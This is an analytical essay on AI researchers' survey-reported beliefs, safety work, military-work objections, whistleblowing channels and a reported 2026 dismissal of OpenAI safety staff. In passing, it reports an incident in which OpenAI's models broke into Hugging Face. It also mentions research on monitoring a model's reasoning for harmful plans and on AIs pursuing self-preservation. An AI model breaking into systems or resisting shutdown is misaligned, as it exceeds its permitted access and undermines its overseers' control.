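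Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that the high-responsibility passage raised people's intentions and the low-responsibility one lowered them. But they had no group that read a neutral passage, so either effect alone could account for the whole difference. They also measured attitudes to inequality after participants had read the passage, so the passage may have influenced those answers too. The article refers to "AI programmers", but participants only had to be computer programmers living in the United States.

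A bigger problem is that people who read the second passage could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. They had just read that experts expect programmers to fight bias, and were then asked whether they would fight it themselves. The study took about five minutes, and nobody had to correct anything.

Correcting bias at work usually requires some sacrifice, which agreeing with a statement does not. Suppose an engineer finds a week before launch that a hiring tool ranks women too low. Fixing it would take a month, and the engineer would have to persuade a manager, disappoint a client and perhaps lose a bonus. A passage that moves the engineer's answer from 5 to 6 on a scale may not affect whether the engineer fixes the tool, or its effect may have worn off by then. Researchers could measure conduct by giving programmers a biased dataset, offering a bonus for finishing quickly, and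 counting how many stop to fix the data.

The experiment suggests that programmers' statements about their responsibilities are easy to shift. Participants who read the high-responsibility passage scored 5.57 on a separate scale of how responsible they felt, compared with 4.80 for the others. If a few paragraphs can shift these answers, an interviewer's opening remarks or the previous question in a survey might too.

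### Misjudging what colleagues believe

Both passages cited the views of "leading experts", and researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues think may similarly affect what they are willing to say. These beliefs are often wrong. In their 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. Of those surveyed, 89% thought the field had done more good than harm and 87% thought it would in future, but the average guess was more than 15 percentage points too low in both cases.

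Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate. Optimists who believe that many colleagues disagree with them may keep quiet, which makes optimists look even rarer. People who doubt the field may overestimate how many colleagues share their doubts.

The way respondents made their guesses could also have produced much of the error. They chose one of five 20-point ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. When the true figure is near the top of the scale, almost any mistake lowers the average. Suppose half the respondents correctly chose 80–100% for the future question, and the other half had no idea and chose 40–60%. The average guess would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%, which is 17 points too low even though nobody thought that most of their colleagues were pessimists.

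Other answers support this explanation. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, by 19 points. If critics dominated the debate, we would expect people to overestimate that number. But guessing towards the middle can't explain every error, because about half of respondents thought that theories of language structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP, and the average guess was at least 12 points lower.

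Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. This is a reason to be cautious when an employee of an AI company describes what most people there believe, as Marks did when he wrote that senior staff are the most worried.

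## Whether these beliefs lead researchers to work on safety or to object

Far more AI researchers approve of safety research than work on it. Many say in surveys that they would refuse or protest against some kinds of work, but it is harder to find out how many have done so.

### Approving of safety research and working on it

The most direct comparison between these beliefs and views on safety comes from the 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, 17% of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance of the worst long-run outcome was 2%. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report what the same people thought about AI safety, defined in the survey as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.

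Of these authors, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority, about the same share as in the later ESPAI waves. Only 15% chose the top point on a five-point scale of familiarity, "very familiar (worked on the topic)". That figure is a rough estimate of how many had done safety research, because someone could know the topic very well without having worked on it. The definition of AI safety is also broad enough that a researcher who had trained an image classifier to handle blurry photographs could reasonably have chosen the top point.

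The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people were doing technical safety research full time, based on a count of people at organisations that work on risks from advanced AI. Both figures are probably too low for 2026, and McAleese's likely leaves out many academics.

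The gap doesn't show that researchers are insincere. If safety makes up 2% of AI research and most researchers want that share to double, only one in 50 needs to switch to safety. The others may be right that they would be more useful where they are, but everyone can also assume that somebody else will switch.

Support for a rule that could delay one's own papers is a slightly better test. In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety and those who wanted it to have more priority. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said they must always share the trained model. Most respondents therefore did not rule out withholding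 a dangerous system, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep models private.

Ethical review has stopped few papers in practice. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds in 2020, when it accepted 1,898.

### Does unfamiliarity explain a lack of concern?

One explanation for the gap is that most AI researchers don't know much about safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had done the same fellowship as Field.

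Among the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI isn't worth worrying about. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI, and others may have agreed with the first statement because it sounded responsible.

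Field also asked about terms from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, because these help with almost anything. For example, an AI that runs a shop and an AI that proves theorems would both get more done if nobody switched them off. Of the respondents, 21% said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it, though the paper's abstract incorrectly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

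People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The reverse is at least as plausible, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about topics such as instrumental convergence than people who think the subject is silly. The safety researchers in the sample, for example, had chosen the subject as a career.

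There were only about eight of them, but a rough calculation suggests that they could account for most of one of Field's main results. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 none at all.) On a five-point scale of agreement with that view, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3. Given how widely the answers varied, this implies a correlation of about −0.39 between being a safety researcher and holding the view. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems reasonable, the two together would produce

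−0.39 × 0.5 ≈ −0.2

even if knowing the term made no difference to anybody else's opinion.

The result on turning AI off holds up better. About 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight", and four of them (15%) thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI. If we leave out the safety researchers, assuming they all knew the term and disagreed, the share rises to four out of about 18, or about 22%. That is still well below 41%, but the sample is very small.

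Field ran an experiment that bears on the direction of causation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

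This counts against the idea that a few pages of argument would change many minds. It can't show that learning about safety has no effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and each spent at most a few minutes on the subject. People can also have the worry without knowing the vocabulary. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea.

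A survey of AI safety leaders raises the same problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending an invitation-only summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. The ESPAI median was 5% for a similar question about AI alone, whereas the leaders' question covered all causes.

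The leaders' figure of 25% may be better informed, since they have spent much more time on the subject than the typical conference author. But many of them probably chose this career because they were already worried, so we would expect high numbers even if studying AI risk had no effect on anyone's opinion. They could still be right, but their estimates are only as credible as the arguments behind them.

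Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by following people over time. A course on AI safety with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, then ask all the applicants for their estimates a year later. If those who got in had become more worried than those who didn't, learning about the subject would be the likely cause.

Even strong concern doesn't always lead people to technical research. The summit's organisers asked people to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research. It ranked tenth of 14, behind advocacy, policy work and relations between the United States and China. Some of the most worried people evidently think other fields need resources more, so counting safety researchers will miss some of what people do out of concern.

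### Why developers stay out of responsible-AI work

Most developers will never work on extinction risk, but many could look for ordinary harms in their own products. Companies call this "responsible AI" and often provide checklists and training for it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines why so many developers ignore them.

In 2023, researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team was trying to introduce responsible-AI practices. The team had written templates, offered training and coached people individually. Yet in the project meetings the researchers attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her. Another team filled them in after the work was done, so it could show them to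 clients. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

Nahar and colleagues think news coverage may be partly to blame. Developers have read many stories about AI that discriminates by race or gender, so if their product has no obvious connection with either, they conclude that the subject doesn't concern them. They may then overlook privacy, safety or unfairness to other groups.

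The team tried to overcome this with what they call "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of severe and surprising harm caused by the developer's own product. A language model writes them from a description of the product. In one example, a company uses AI to decide which lifts to repair first. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift breaks down with the one disabled employee inside.

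In a trial, 29 practitioners each listed possible harms from one of their own projects, without any stories. They then considered a different kind of harm from the same project, with either sticky stories or plainer ones of similar length.

| Type of story in the second task | Time on first task | Time on second task | New categories of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
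| Sticky | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on tools that write computer code, began by saying, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, they called one very implausible, but then realised that such a tool could work badly for people whose code wasn't written in English. They had thought of this as a technical fault and hadn't known that it counted as a responsible AI issue.

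This is fairly good evidence that some developers fail to mention harms because they haven't thought of them, and it fits the interview finding that surprises from outside the technical work lead people to imagine harm. It is weaker evidence about what developers do. Two months later the team wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six of those who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. But people who had changed nothing had less reason to reply, and nobody checked whether the reported changes had been made.

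A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. The stories were meant to be dramatic, and a developer who spends a month guarding against a freak accident may neglect a duller problem that affects thousands of users.

The study classed six of the 29 as "indifferents", who called responsible AI important but described little in their past work that reflected it. Only two openly dismissed it, but Nahar and colleagues suspect that some of the indifferents were really dismissive and too polite to say so. Another seven followed responsible-AI procedures mainly because their employers required it. An opinion survey would probably have recorded most of these 15 people as supporters.

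### Refusing military work

AI researchers have objected most visibly to military work. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three military uses of AI. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on logistics.

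Respondents who opposed a use also said what they would do if their own organisation took it on. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to, which implies that about 74% of all respondents were opponents (0.31 ÷ 0.42). Three quarters of opponents, or about 55% of all respondents, said they would avoid working on the project, and 25% of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

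These are predictions about an imaginary situation, and "resign or threaten to resign" groups resigning with threatening to, which is a much smaller step. Google's staff had faced a real decision the year before, when the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google's parent company had around 85,000 employees at the time, so about 4% signed and about 0.01% resigned.

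The comparison is unfair in some ways. Maven analysed images and didn't fire weapons, and many employees were not engineers. People who would have resigned later also had no reason to once Google gave in and decided, in June 2018, not to renew the contract. Of the researchers surveyed in 2019, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

The letter changed what Google did but didn't end the project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* (2026), Maven now lets 20 people do targeting work that used to take 2,000, and it has used a model made by Anthropic. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The protest may have delayed Maven or made it more expensive, which would matter to the people who signed. But employees who want to prevent a use of AI altogether need other companies to refuse as well.

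Many practitioners don't object to military work in general. Most of the 160 American AI professionals CSET surveyed about Defense Department projects were positive or neutral about working on them. As in the 2019 survey, they were more opposed to battlefield uses than to others. For example, someone could help the army predict when its trucks will need new brakes but refuse to help it choose targets.

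In 2026 the first objection came from Anthropic's management, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models to select and kill targets without human involvement because it thought the models were not yet reliable enough. It also objected to their use for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later made one with OpenAI that, according to the Center for AI Safety, allows such autonomous use. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon.

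Unlike in 2018, the customer could turn to a competitor almost immediately. A protest at a single company is therefore less likely to succeed, and staff at rival companies have a reason to act together, as the signatories of the 2026 letter tried to do.

### Where staff can take a concern

For an engineer who discovers something dangerous, the usual alternative to resigning or writing to a newspaper is an internal whistleblowing channel, which lets staff report concerns with some protection from punishment. In the summer of 2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reported that five of the six leading AI companies it examined did not publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI is a nonprofit that works to protect people who speak up at AI companies. It was judging openness, so an unpublished policy could still be good.

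OpenAI was the exception, publishing its policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from late 2025, criticises the policy as vague about how it protects people. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. OpenAI can also fire most of its staff without giving a reason, and those it fires can lose the prospect of valuable shares.

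Anthropic was about to publish its own policy at the time. One company, which AIWI would not name, had sent the nonprofit a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for openness.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), at least one AI company reported that former employees and contractors had fewer channels for raising concerns and less protection from retaliation than current staff. This matters because many of the best-known warnings have come from people who had already resigned.

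The law fills some of these gaps. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models. But as Transformer notes, it covers a narrower group of workers than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before, and it sets a higher bar for what they may disclose. A general law against retaliation may not help much either if it protects only reports of illegal conduct, because an engineer might be worried about a model that breaks no law but could still cause a catastrophe.

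Nobody has good figures on how many lab employees keep concerns to themselves. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government that described significant worries about safety among workers at leading AI companies. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people know about, what prevents them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be out yet.

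Anonymity will make those results hard to interpret. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to spot impostors partly with questions about details only insiders would know. Staff with grievances may also be overrepresented.

AIWI also looked at what happened to six whistleblowers who had made their names public. Three had founded organisations that now try to hold AI companies to account, one still worked for the company in question, and one had won in court but couldn't find a job. AIWI also found sixteen cases from roughly the year to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Employees can't use these numbers to judge how risky it is to speak up, because the numbers leave out anyone who raised a concern quietly, whether the company fixed the problem or pushed the person out.

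### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

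OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three but didn't disclose what they had done.

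The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about one of the company's models to the press, and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. Their explanations differ from person to person:

| | Reason or conduct at issue | The researcher's reply |
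|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He says OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She says OpenAI told her it was that she had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes |
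| Balesni | The letter describes his work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | He removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believed that senior staff supported the work |

Balesni studied whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it is planning something harmful. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

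Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may be unable to give details without revealing the information it wants to protect, but without them its account can't be checked. The researchers have given specific explanations, though only of the accusations they know about, and they have an obvious interest in protecting their reputations. Both accounts may also be partly true. Korbak could have broken a rule that OpenAI had never made clear, or the company could have enforced a rule against him that it would have ignored for someone less troublesome.

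Whistleblowing policies might not have helped, because much of the dispute is about ordinary work. The three deny being the source of the leak and say they were talking to outside organisations as part of their jobs. They ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with such organisations, which would be useful whichever account is true. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also fear OpenAI will go back on a recent safety commitment, and that the company denies having abandoned it. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

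Korbak and colleagues are most concerned about the employees who remain. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that if conduct "considered normal last month" is now a reason for dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. The effect on staff depends on what they believe happened, so even a fully justified dismissal could silence people if the company doesn't explain it. There is no independent measure of whether the dismissals have silenced people. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but the company had endorsed that statement, so signing it was much safer than criticising a decision by one's own manager.

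Fear of dismissal causes a larger proportional drop in the chance that anyone reports a problem when fewer people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows about a flaw has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, and a controversial dismissal halves this to 1.5%. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 95% to 78%. If only ten know, it falls from 26% to 14%. Safety teams are small, and their members are often the only people who have seen how a model behaves before its release.
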